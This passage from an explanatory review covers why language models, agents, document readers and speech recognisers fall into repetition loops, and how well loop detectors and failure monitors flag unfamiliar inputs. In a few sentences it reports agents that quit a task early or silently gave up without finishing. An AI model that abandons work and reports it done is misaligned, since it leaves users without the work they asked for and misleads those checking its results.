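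Xu and colleagues add that the cache stabilises the loop. When the cache keeps every token, this effect must come from the repeated text itself, because recomputing the keys and values from that text would give the same numbers. The cache can have its own effect when a program discards part of it to save memory. One such method, H2O, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones.

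LoopGuard does the reverse. It checks the last 256 tokens for signs of repetition, and if they persist, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text and some recent tokens from outside the loop, and the model continues from there. Xu and colleagues tested it on two small models under greedy decoding, with a limit of 2,500 output tokens. In 300 prompts, averaging 3,853 tokens, the model had to list every person, place and organisation in a news transcript. Another 200, averaging 5,376 tokens, gave it a story to interpret, correct and expand in endless rounds. (They call this set LoopBench, but it is unrelated to the benchmark of that name in the previous section.)

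| Prompts | Model | Full cache | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| News | Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Stories | Llama 3.2 1B | 94.7% | 100% | 2.3% |

LoopGuard reduced looping by deleting the repeated text after a loop had formed, which is good evidence that this text sustains the loop. A smaller context alone does not explain the improvement. H2O had the same budget of 1,024 cached tokens, and a version of LoopGuard that pruned the cache whether or not there was a loop still left 79.8% of outputs looping.

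The results from Xu and colleagues are not evidence that long inputs cause loops, because they wrote the prompts to provoke loops and did not vary their length. They also asked for a procedure with no end in the story prompts, so some of the repetition was requested. The low loop rates may leave out some loops, because an output counted as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the limit. The rates also don't show that the lists were correct, because the tests on these prompts measured only repetition and length. LoopGuard usually had to step in three to five times per output, so the text often started to repeat again.

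Losing access to the prompt can also cause loops, even when the prompt is short. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) tests a way to save memory by hiding the prompt's keys and values from some of a model's layers. When all prompt tokens were hidden from those layers, more outputs ended in loops, especially on trivia questions and grade-school maths.

### Inputs longer than the training texts

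If researchers know the longest context used to train a model, they can tell exactly when an input is longer than anything in its training. For example, a model trained on passages of up to 2,000 tokens has had no training on position 8,000, even if the text there is ordinary.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) examines models that compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. When the training passages were too short, perplexity rose steeply beyond the training length. One small model, trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, showed this rise only after training on more than 7.5 times the usual amount of text for its size. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that longer training has the same effect on transformers, and attributes it to overfitting to the training length. The damage is avoidable, since a version of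 the SmolLM3 model trained only on 4,000-token contexts, with parts of the network randomly switched off during later training, could still find a planted sentence in texts 64 times as long.

These studies measured prediction and retrieval. A rise in perplexity does not show that a model is looping, because looping text is usually very predictable to the model that writes it. *RangeSWA* (2026) describes repetition beyond the training length, but in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing them one by one, so the mechanism may be different.

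There is little evidence about loops in ordinary models with long inputs. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in two of ten samples on a Chinese task with 24,000 to 32,000 tokens of preceding text, and in none of three others. Under a stricter definition of repetition, the rate was 4% to 6%. Fine-tuning on 200 clean long examples reduced the rate on this task from 20% to zero. This suggests that training on long inputs helps, but a model that still repeated itself 20% of the time would produce ten clean samples about 11% of the time.

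A long context can also make agents stop too soon instead of looping. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which increases the amount of context in a controlled way, this tended to happen as the context grew. One agent had to find every product in a catalogue that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and finished without looking at the rest.

### Long outputs have more chances to loop

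Long outputs would loop more often than short ones even if a model were no more likely to start a loop at token 20,000 than at token 200. If the model had a 0.1% chance of starting a loop in every 100 tokens, about 1% of 1,000-token outputs would loop, compared with about 26% of 30,000-token outputs. This fits the finding of Lee and colleagues that changing two tokens at the onset often prevents a loop, since a longer text has more places where such tokens can occur.

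Loops also make outputs long, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence of which caused which. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the output limit for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and about as many answers hit the limit as before, so most of the answers that ran past 32,000 tokens were not about to finish. The study did not count loops, but Pipis and colleagues found that this model often loops under greedy decoding.

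A fair test would measure what share of the outputs not yet looping at each point start to loop within the next few hundred tokens. If length causes loops, that share should rise as outputs get longer. Xu and colleagues come closest by plotting the share of outputs that had not yet collapsed at each step. LoopGuard intervened mostly between tokens 800 and 1,300 and hardly ever before token 400, so the risk seemed to grow with length. But the model may just have run out of names to list by then. In one printed example, it lists US government bodies, begins to repeat some of them, and finally writes "U.S. Air Force Academy" over and over.

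*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) gives a book-length example. The text is coherent for 18 chapters, loses its grammar in chapters 19 and 20, and in chapter 21 repeats phrases such as "greatly esteemed" without end. The paper attributes this to attention that is no longer concentrated on relevant parts of the context. But by chapter 21 the model was also continuing two chapters of near-gibberish, so here too, a single case can't show whether the length or the gibberish caused the repetition.

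### Agents that repeat actions

An agent can be stuck without repeating a sentence, because it can give a new reason each time it makes the same tool call. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a looping action as a call that the agent has made before, with the same arguments and the same result. With $a_t$ for the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ for its result, step $t$ is a looping action if

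$$(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

In one run that looped, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found as visited, so it got the same coordinates each time. Checking an inbox twice does not count as a loop if the second check finds a new message.

Under this definition, a run with a single repeat counts as looping, even if the agent later succeeds. Agent platforms can allow far more repetition. OpenHands, for example, treats an agent as stuck after the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

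The history experiments in *DeLoop* are the best test so far of whether a long history causes loops, and their results mostly suggest that it doesn't. On a set of tool-use tasks called CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when its context held the full history. The rate was 57.3% when the program summarised older steps once the history passed 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

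To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 agent histories, each cut off just before the agent's next action, and made a second version of each without the record of the latest tool call and its result. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Length can't explain the gap, since the two versions differ by only one step. Making a call is reasonable when there is no record of it, so loops of this kind come from missing information and have little in common with loops in which a model copies its own text.

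Missing records of past calls only partly explain the looping. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. Summaries that listed every past call did not help, with loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%.

Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them, at 85% against 68% for Qwen3-8B and 48% against 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But looping runs are also longer, by 10.5 actions on average for Qwen3-8B, and a hard task could cause both the extra actions and the failure. Removing the loops is a better test of whether they do harm. Chen and colleagues paired each looping action with the agent's next action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the loop-breaking action. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and its runs became two-thirds shorter, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. In this model,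 loops were mostly a symptom of failure. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops may make larger models fail tasks they could otherwise finish.

### Observations from very long runs

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is a common source for the idea that long histories cause loops. It describes an independent developer's project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue and took 813 hours to finish its first run. As the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model also generally did worse with very long contexts. On one test of finding several items in a long text, it scored 58.0% with up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% with a million. Google calls the Pokémon observation anecdotal, and nobody compared the same stage of the game with shorter and longer histories.

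In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) looked for an effect of context length. Their agents ran a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages and could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens. All the models had runs that failed. One o3-mini agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the visible history filled up was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its visible history filled up.

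However, nine averages can't rule out a sizeable effect, and another of their tests suggests one. GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer visible history than a shorter one, though there were only five runs per setting. The breakdowns usually began when an agent was wrong about its situation. For example, one agent assumed that a delivery had arrived in the morning when it was due later that day, failed to stock the machine, and then tried to fix a problem that waiting would have solved.

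Some endless runs are caused by the program around the model, not by the model's context. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines loops that occur when no limit on turns, retries or spending covers the program's path back to the model. A limit would end these runs, but it also ends healthy ones. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), runs in which an agent's behaviour broke down after an error were longer than the others, and stopping runs after a set number of steps greatly reduced the agents' usefulness.

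### Entropy before a loop

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues tracked action entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in each action. In agents that work through a computer's command line, action entropy drifted below its usual level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. A program that detected this growing certainty could intervene before the agent got stuck.

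To detect the drift, they use the Mann–Whitney U test to compare recent entropy values with baseline values from runs that did not loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. For example, if the recent values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the baseline values are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs. If nothing had changed, it would be lower in about half of them on average. The standard test assumes independent values, but neighbouring turns in one run are not independent, so its p-value can't serve as a false-alarm rate.

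Entropy may also fall during long runs even without a loop. *UltraHorizon* (2025) plots entropy for the model GLM-4.5 in three environments and finds that the median declines steadily with position. The paper interprets this as agents becoming locked into their early habits. A monitor should therefore compare each run with healthy runs at the same stage, or length alone may set off the alarm.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues also tried two remedies:

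| Model | Loop rate | With adaptive temperature | With summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Summaries reduced loops here but doubled them in CodeGym. A likely reason is that the CodeGym program summarised every long history, including useful records, while the summaries here are meant for agents already drifting towards a loop, whose recent history is less worth keeping. LoopGuard showed a similar difference between pruning constantly and pruning at the right time.

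Another monitor, from *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), uses entropy to measure how evenly an agent's last five calls are spread over its tools, and treats a sudden rise as the start of a "meltdown". By this measure, up to 19% of runs by the strongest models tested melted down. This entropy describes the mix of tools, not the model's certainty, so the two results don't conflict. But five identical calls have an entropy of zero, so the monitor would miss the simplest action loop, even though the paper's description of a meltdown includes it.

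### Failure monitors for agents

Most agent monitors try to predict failure in general, with loops as one sign among several. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on records of finished runs, labelled only as successes or failures. After each step, the network estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The paper sets the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger it. On four benchmarks, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, averaged over different warning periods. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, these rates mean 28 to 47 correct alarms and about 95 false ones. The monitor raised alarms earlier than the methods it was compared with. In one failed run of 20 steps, the first alarm came at step 13.

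Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trains a monitor on healthy runs only. It learns to predict an agent's next step from the text, the model's uncertainty and the tools in use, and raises an alarm when the prediction errors add up. Dubey compared it with fixed checks that recompute the total an agent reports from the tool results it received:

| Monitor and setting | Failures caught | False alarms |
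|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor, usual temperature | 54% | 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%) |
| Learned monitor, temperature 0.9 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Fixed checks, usual temperature | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Fixed checks, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 0 of 38 |

The learned monitor is fragile. It raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs in another high-temperature set, and on 75% when Dubey moved it from a Qwen agent to a Llama agent without recalibrating it. The fixed checks carried over to the Llama agent unchanged, but they suit only tasks whose answer a program can recompute.

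Looping was among the easiest failures for the learned monitor to detect. It caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the collection of runs. But Dubey had induced those loops deliberately. Of 30 runs without interference, 11 failed, none by looping. In seven of those 11, the agent silently gave up.

Few of these comparisons account for the length of a run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) do so in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, using 660 customer-service runs. They score each method by the chance that it ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Counting steps scored 0.716, and a detector of repeated cycles scored 0.670. A monitor of the model's internal activity scored 0.787, but only 0.679 after they removed the effect of length. The link between length and failure also depended on the task. Failed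 runs had longer transcripts than successful ones for airline bookings, but slightly shorter ones for shop orders. Most failures contained no cycle to detect, because the agent handed the task back before finishing it.

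## How often does an unfamiliar input make a model loop?

Most of the failed customer-service runs contained no cycle, so even a perfect loop detector would have missed them. Likewise, a loop detector can catch unfamiliar inputs only when they cause loops. If only 5% of them do, a perfect detector will miss the other 95%. Even if most unfamiliar inputs cause loops, the detector is useful for identifying them only if familiar inputs loop much less often.

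### Pages unlike the training pages

Document reading is the best case for treating loops as a sign of failure. Nougat, a model from Meta, takes an image of a page and writes out its text, formulas and tables. Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues (2023) trained it on 8.2 million pages. More than 90% came from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and nearly all were in English. Because the training set is so uniform, it is fairly easy to tell which pages are unfamiliar to the model.

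Nougat looped on 1.5% of the test pages under greedy decoding. It looped more often on other kinds of document, though Blecher and colleagues don't say how much more. On pages in non-Latin scripts, it began to repeat itself immediately. If that holds for every such page, a loop alarm would catch all of them.

In a small test, an unfamiliar language alone did not make Nougat loop. The model handled other languages that use the Latin alphabet, except that it replaced their special characters with the nearest plain letters. A French page might therefore lose its accents without triggering a loop detector. Scanned pages from old textbooks also came out mostly readable.

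Nougat usually began to loop after making a mistake. On one textbook page, it wrote a comma in place of a full stop and then got stuck. Unfamiliar pages may therefore cause loops indirectly, by causing more mistakes. To help the model carry on after an error, Blecher and colleagues replaced random tokens in the training text with wrong ones. With this change, failed conversions of unfamiliar documents fell by 32%. A loop alarm would therefore have caught fewer of these documents, even though they were just as unfamiliar as before.

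Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *LOCR*, compared how often Nougat loops on familiar and unfamiliar documents. They ran it on a general sample from arXiv, 1,000 papers about quantum physics and 1,000 about marketing, and found loops with Nougat's own detector. They also tested LOCR, their modified version of a smaller Nougat model.

| Papers | Nougat: pages that loop | Nougat: papers with a looping page | LOCR: pages that loop | LOCR: papers with a looping page |
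|---|---|---|---|---|
| General arXiv sample | 4.4% | 27.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Quantum physics | 13.2% | 55.4% | 1.3% | 9.2% |
| Marketing | 8.1% | 60.2% | 1.8% | 17.4% |

Sun and colleagues treat the quantum physics and marketing papers as unfamiliar. On that view, flagging every page where Nougat loops would catch 13.2% of the quantum physics pages and 8.1% of the marketing pages, along with 4.4% of the familiar pages. Flagging a whole paper if any page loops would catch more than half of the unfamiliar papers, but also 28% of the familiar ones.

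Quantum physics was probably familiar to Nougat, because arXiv hosts many papers on it. Sun and colleagues also mention the longer and more complex formulas in unfamiliar papers, which make a page harder whether or not its subject is new. Layout also matters. Nougat looped on the first page of 16.9% of the marketing papers, about twice its rate for marketing pages in general, and first pages tend to have the most complicated layout.

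The looping rate for familiar pages is uncertain. Nougat looped on 1.5% of arXiv pages in Meta's test and on 4.4% in the later one. The rates for these two familiar samples differ by a factor of three, as much as the rates for the quantum physics pages and the general sample.

Sun and colleagues had found that Nougat's attention could not focus on the right part of a complicated page. LOCR looped much less because it predicts where on the page the next token is, and a penalty makes it less likely to return to a spot it has already read. At the setting in the table, each token found at a spot multiplies that spot's weight by 0.85, so ten tokens reduce the weight to about 20% of its original value.

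Predicting positions without this penalty increased looping, to 18.1% of the quantum physics pages. The penalty cut the rate to 1.3%. LOCR, too, was trained on arXiv papers, so the improvement did not depend on making quantum physics or marketing more familiar. Because the model read pages better, a loop alarm would have to flag only about a tenth as many quantum physics pages.

### Training a reader on the unfamiliar pages

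If unfamiliarity causes loops, training a model on the unfamiliar kind of page should reduce them. In *DharmaOCR*, Dharma-AI, which develops document readers, fine-tuned five open models on about 40,000 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, and tested them on 496 other pages of printed, handwritten and legal text. An output counted as a loop if it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and contained repeated n-grams. The score in brackets measures how closely the output matched the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match.

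| Model | Loops before fine-tuning (score) | Loops after fine-tuning (score) | Loops after further preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% (0.823) | 1.01% (0.928) | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% (0.791) | 1.61% (0.917) | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% (0.839) | 1.61% (0.904) | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% (0.549) | 3.23% (0.819) | 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% (0.214) | 16.13% (0.640) | 4.03% |

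Fine-tuning reduced loops in four of the five models, but in the first three rows the drop was two to five pages, which could be chance. Gemma's loop rate halved. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from three looping pages to 16, although its transcriptions became far more accurate. Making a model familiar with a kind of page evidently doesn't guarantee that it will loop less on it.

The last column shows the effect of DPO, the preference-training method described earlier. The researchers used looping outputs as examples of what to avoid, and loops became rarer in all five models. DPO reused pages from the earlier fine-tuning data, so new kinds of document can't explain the improvement.

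A model can also read a page badly without looping. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the lowest loop rate of the five models and the second-lowest score. Gemma 3 4B could hardly read the pages, yet it looped on only a third of them. Checking for loops would have missed most of the bad transcriptions from both models.

Five other open models, tested without fine-tuning, looped on between 5.65% of the pages (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 21.98% (DeepSeek-OCR). Every model read the same pages, so the choice of model alone determined whether a loop alarm would go off on one page in 165 or one in three. The comparison lists scores but no loop rates for commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It also has no matching set of familiar pages, so it can't show how many of the loops were due to the Portuguese text or the handwriting.

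### Recordings without speech

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, writes its transcripts one token at a time. Recordings without speech are a convenient test because the correct transcript is empty, so any words in the output are invented. These recordings may not be entirely unfamiliar, however, since Whisper has a special token for audio without speech and its training data presumably contained some.

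Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran the large-v3 version of Whisper on 301,317 non-speech clips, including animal sounds, machines, noise and silence. Whisper invented text for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%. Of these invented transcripts, 11,049 looped, which is 9.1% of them and about 3.7% of all clips. For every 1,000 clips, a perfect loop detector would catch about 37 invented transcripts and miss about 366.

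Most of the hallucinations look like ordinary speech. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", accounted for about 35% of them, probably because Whisper learned from the transcripts of online videos. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) found that large-v3 invented text for 44% of the clips in one collection of environmental sounds, even with a filter that discards output when the model gives a high probability to the absence of speech.

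Loops were even rarer relative to invented text in a September 2026 study. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 4,421 real clips without a voice. The model wrote words for 99.9% of the clips and looped on 0.8%.

Zolkepli collected the clips by looking for failures, so the 99.9% is not a natural rate. A program ran large-v3 on several audio collections and kept a clip if the model wrote words where a separate detector found no speech, or if its output contained a run of at least six repeated tokens. The 0.8% is therefore close to the share of inventions that loop. The comparable figure from Barański and colleagues is 9.1%, not 3.7%. They also counted repeated phrases, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

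Zolkepli's results give little reason to treat a loop as a sign of missing speech. On real speech in 58 languages, large-v3 looped on 0.9% of the clips, about as often as on the clips without a voice. Some of those languages may be unfamiliar to Whisper, since it transcribes Amharic, Khmer and Somali very badly. Loops also depended on the model. When Zolkepli ran a faster version called turbo on clips on which large-v3 had looped, turbo looped on only 17.2% of them.

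Zolkepli also fine-tuned large-v3 on audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts, along with some real speech. The best version, according to the paper, wrote words for 47.8% of the voice-free clips and looped on 0.5%. With another version, the share of clips given words fell only to 90.0%, and the loop rate rose to 2.3%. As with the Portuguese pages, training on difficult material did not reliably reduce loops.

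### Clip length and added noise

Barański and colleagues also cut or extended 200 recordings without speech to fixed lengths. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Clip length | Clips with invented text | Inventions that loop | Clips that loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 9.6% | 6.0% |

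None of the clips contained speech, but the 30-second clips led to loops about 15 times as often as the 10-second clips. The one-second clips led to invented text more than half the time but almost never to a loop.

The kind of sound mattered less than its length. In a separate set of 10-second clips, about 8% of those with animal sounds led to loops, compared with 3% to 6% for other categories. Some of the animal loops may not be errors, because the invented text often included words such as "woof", and a transcript that repeats "woof" is a fair description of a barking dog.

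Loops were much more common when noise surrounded real speech. The researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, averaging about ten seconds each, and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. Whisper looped on about 0.3% of the files with one second of added sound, 9% with 10 seconds, and 34% with 30 seconds. An alarm that detects loops would therefore flag about a third of the files with the longest additions.

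Loops made up nearly 80% of the hallucinations the researchers detected in these files. That share is probably too high, because they counted only loops and phrases from a list of common hallucinations. The unfamiliar sounds may not be the only cause of the loops. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and hallucinations were more common in files longer than that. Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules Whisper applies to long files are partly responsible.

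Removing non-speech audio before transcription, a common safeguard, would remove most of these alarms along with the errors. When the researchers did this with an effective speech detector, the share of files with a detected hallucination fell from about 21% to 0.2%.

### Damaged speech and newer recognisers

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested older and newer speech recognisers on the same damaged recordings. They silenced several stretches of each of about 26,000 recordings, removing 30% of each one, and counted the words each recogniser inserted that had no counterpart in the correct transcript. They also measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.

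| Recogniser | Inserted words | Share of inserted words in loops | Word error rate, undamaged → damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 51,797 | 86% | 11.5% → 57.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% | 7.8% → 36.8% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4,552 | 30% | 6.6% → 35.8% |
| Granite-Speech 2B and 8B | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49–57% | 9.0% → 43.4% and 8.0% → 38.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1,353 | 3% | 4.7% → 33.9% |

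The loop figures are shares of inserted words, so they don't show how many recordings would set off an alarm. A single loop can repeat a phrase hundreds of times. If each of Whisper small's loops contained 200 words, its roughly 44,500 looping words would come from about 220 recordings, fewer than 1% of the total.

A loop detector would be almost useless for Qwen3-ASR here. The damage raised the model's word error rate sevenfold, but only about 40 of the words it inserted across all the recordings belonged to loops. Most of the others were function words or false content, which a loop detector can't catch.

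Qwen3-ASR, Canary and Granite all pass the audio to a language model that had already learned from text, whereas Whisper's decoder learned from transcripts of audio. The newer design doesn't prevent loops by itself, since Granite's share is higher than Whisper large-v3's. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to compression. Granite condenses the audio most before passing it to the language model, and Qwen3-ASR condenses it least. This explanation fits the results, but the comparison covers only a few models, which come from different companies and also differ in training data.

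Accented speech in undamaged recordings is a less artificial test than damaged audio. Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken by people with Indian accents and about one for every 100 spoken by people with US accents. Loops accounted for 43% of the words it inserted in the Indian-accented recordings. In one of those recordings, it wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of" in place of a sentence about a man named Boyd. But the loops contained only about 210 words across 511 recordings, so a few long loops could account for all of them.

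If Indian accents are rare in Whisper's training data, these loops would support using looping as a signal. But Whisper medium, an earlier and smaller version, inserted only 1.5 words per 100 for the same speakers. Making an input more unusual can evidently reduce looping. Adding a large amount of silence should have made the recordings more unusual, but it lowered large-v3's word error rate on Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5%. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the silence disrupted the process behind the hallucinations.

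### Chat models without their usual format

Chat systems normally place each message in a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), Kwon and Zou left out the template and gave 16 open models short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and sometimes only punctuation. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9.

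A text counted as degenerate if it contained a phrase of at least ten characters that occurred at least five times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text. Of the 256,000 texts, 6.8% were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models, so even for Qwen, a loop alarm would have missed about nine texts in ten. Once repetition began, it continued to the token limit in more than 96% of cases, even though the models were sampling. Chen and Wang showed that nucleus sampling at 0.9 can prevent a model from leaving a loop, which may explain why so few texts recovered.

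These inputs may have been familiar to the model. Before developers train a model to chat, it learns from vast amounts of text without a template, and "Let's break this down." is a common English sentence. The inputs were unusual mainly because they set no task, so nothing indicated where the output should end. With a template, the model often replied to the same openings with a short question about what the user wanted. Leaving out the template therefore also made the outputs longer, which gave them more chances to loop.

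Some of the results suggest that length and the lack of an ending contribute to looping. Repetition began after about 6,300 characters on average in the Qwen texts and about 3,000 in the DeepSeek texts. Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in about 28% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 27% of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. People and chat models use these phrases to close a message, so the models may have finished what they had to write and then failed to stop. Separating the effect of the template from that of length would require comparing outputs of equal length with and without the template.

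### Questions about people who do not exist

An invented name guarantees that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) replaced the subjects of questions that call for a list with invented names. One prompt began a list of 25 manga by the invented artist "Haru Tanemura" and left the model to fill in the first entry. The wording of such a prompt is ordinary, so only the facts are unfamiliar.

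The researchers used greedy decoding and classified each entry separately. They counted the first appearance of a false entry as a hallucination and every later appearance as a repetition. Suppose a model lists five titles, A, B, C, C and C, for an artist who has no works. A, B and the first C are hallucinations, and the other two are repetitions. In such a list, a repeated entry always follows at least one invented entry, so a loop alarm would go off only after the model had given false information.

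In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share the same training data, hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters. In larger models, the share rose above 30%, while repetitions became less common. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. The prompt made declining difficult by asking for 25 titles, but in a related test, models that were shown examples of how to decline still produced hallucinations.

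Ivgi and colleagues regard repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as fallbacks for when a model lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. Their "degenerate text" follows a fixed pattern or rephrases earlier statements, which is close to what this reference calls a soft loop. From simplest to most complex, the fallbacks are verbatim repetition, degenerate text and hallucination, and stronger models tend to use the more complex ones. After its first few billion tokens of training, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mainly repeated itself. With more training, it repeated itself less and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones.

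Models trained to follow instructions similarly generally repeated fewer entries and hallucinated more than the versions without this training. Llama 3 70B was an exception because, after this training, it more often ended its list early or changed the subject, and so produced fewer entries of every kind.

Within a single output, the order is reversed, and a model first gives the correct answers it knows, then invents some, and finally rephrases and repeats earlier ones. The researchers' questions about real subjects had at most 15 correct answers, but the prompts asked for up to 25, so the models had to go beyond the correct answers. Whether a loop alarm goes off therefore depends partly on how many answers the user requests. A user who asks for three manga by Haru Tanemura may get three false titles and no repetition, because the list ends before the model runs out of inventions.

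### Fewer loops can mean more hallucinations

If stronger models replace loops with hallucinations, a loop alarm will catch a smaller share of unfamiliar questions as models improve. The alarm could go off less often even if the number of false answers stayed the same or rose. However, Ivgi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may not follow the same pattern.

With damaged audio, loops made up 86% of the words that Whisper small inserted but only 35% of those that large-v3 inserted. Large-v3 also inserted far fewer words in total, so it improved on both measures. Zolkepli found that turbo looped on 4.7% of clips of real speech and large-v3 on 0.9%. Turbo's decoder, the part that writes the text, has four layers instead of 32, so the model with the weaker decoder looped more.

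The document readers don't fit this pattern as well. On the Portuguese pages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped more often than the 3B version before fine-tuning, although it is larger and transcribed much more accurately. Qwen3-VL-8B, from the next generation, looped more often than either. Small recent language models can still loop when their knowledge runs out, as the smallest Gemma 4 model did when listing constellations. Constellations are a familiar subject, so this kind of looping doesn't require an unfamiliar one.

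Ivgi and colleagues found that random sampling, with no change to the model, also reduced repetition but increased hallucinations. When a model lists titles by an artist who never existed, sampling makes it easier to stop repeating an entry, but any new title will still be false. An operator who raises the temperature to stop loops may therefore see fewer alarms while users receive more false answers.

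## When a model loops, was its input unfamiliar?

In the experiments on pages, recordings and invented names, researchers chose the input and counted the loops that followed. An operator whose monitor detects a loop has to work back from the output to its cause. The cause could be an unfamiliar input, a hard but ordinary problem, a low temperature or a fault in the software that runs the model. How strongly a loop suggests that the input was unfamiliar depends on how often the other causes produce loops.

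### Loops on familiar sentences

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, looked for failures on text that, as a whole, closely resembled the training data. They took 5.8 million German sentences with English translations and trained a small translation model on a random two-thirds of them. They removed badly matched pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate. Individual sentences could still contain rare words.

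Hallucinations are so rare in this setting that a random sample would have contained very few. The researchers therefore ran several automatic detectors over all the translations, collected the ones that looked worst, and added others from the most suspicious 0.4%. Professional translators then judged 3,415 of them. The last column shows how many of each kind a rule for repeated phrases flagged.

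| Translators' judgement | Translations | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 0 |
| Wrong, but not a hallucination | 1,073 | 0 |
| Repetitive hallucination | 86 | 32 |
| Fluent hallucination, partly related to the source | 90 | 0 |
| Fluent hallucination, unrelated to the source | 118 | 0 |

The rule counts how often the most common four-word sequence in the translation occurs, and does the same for the source. It raises an alarm if the translation's count is higher by at least two. If a speaker says the same four words three times in German, the English translation can use its most common sequence up to four times without raising an alarm. This comparison explains why all 32 alarms were correct. A translation should repeat itself about as much as its source does, so the source shows how much repetition is legitimate. A monitor of a chat model usually has no source text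 to compare with.

The rule missed the other 54 repetitive hallucinations because it catches only heavy repetition. One translation read "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." The sequence "is the name of" occurs twice, and no sequence in the German sentence repeats, so the difference in counts is only one. Short repeats like this also show that not all of the 86 repetitive hallucinations were loops that ran to a length limit.

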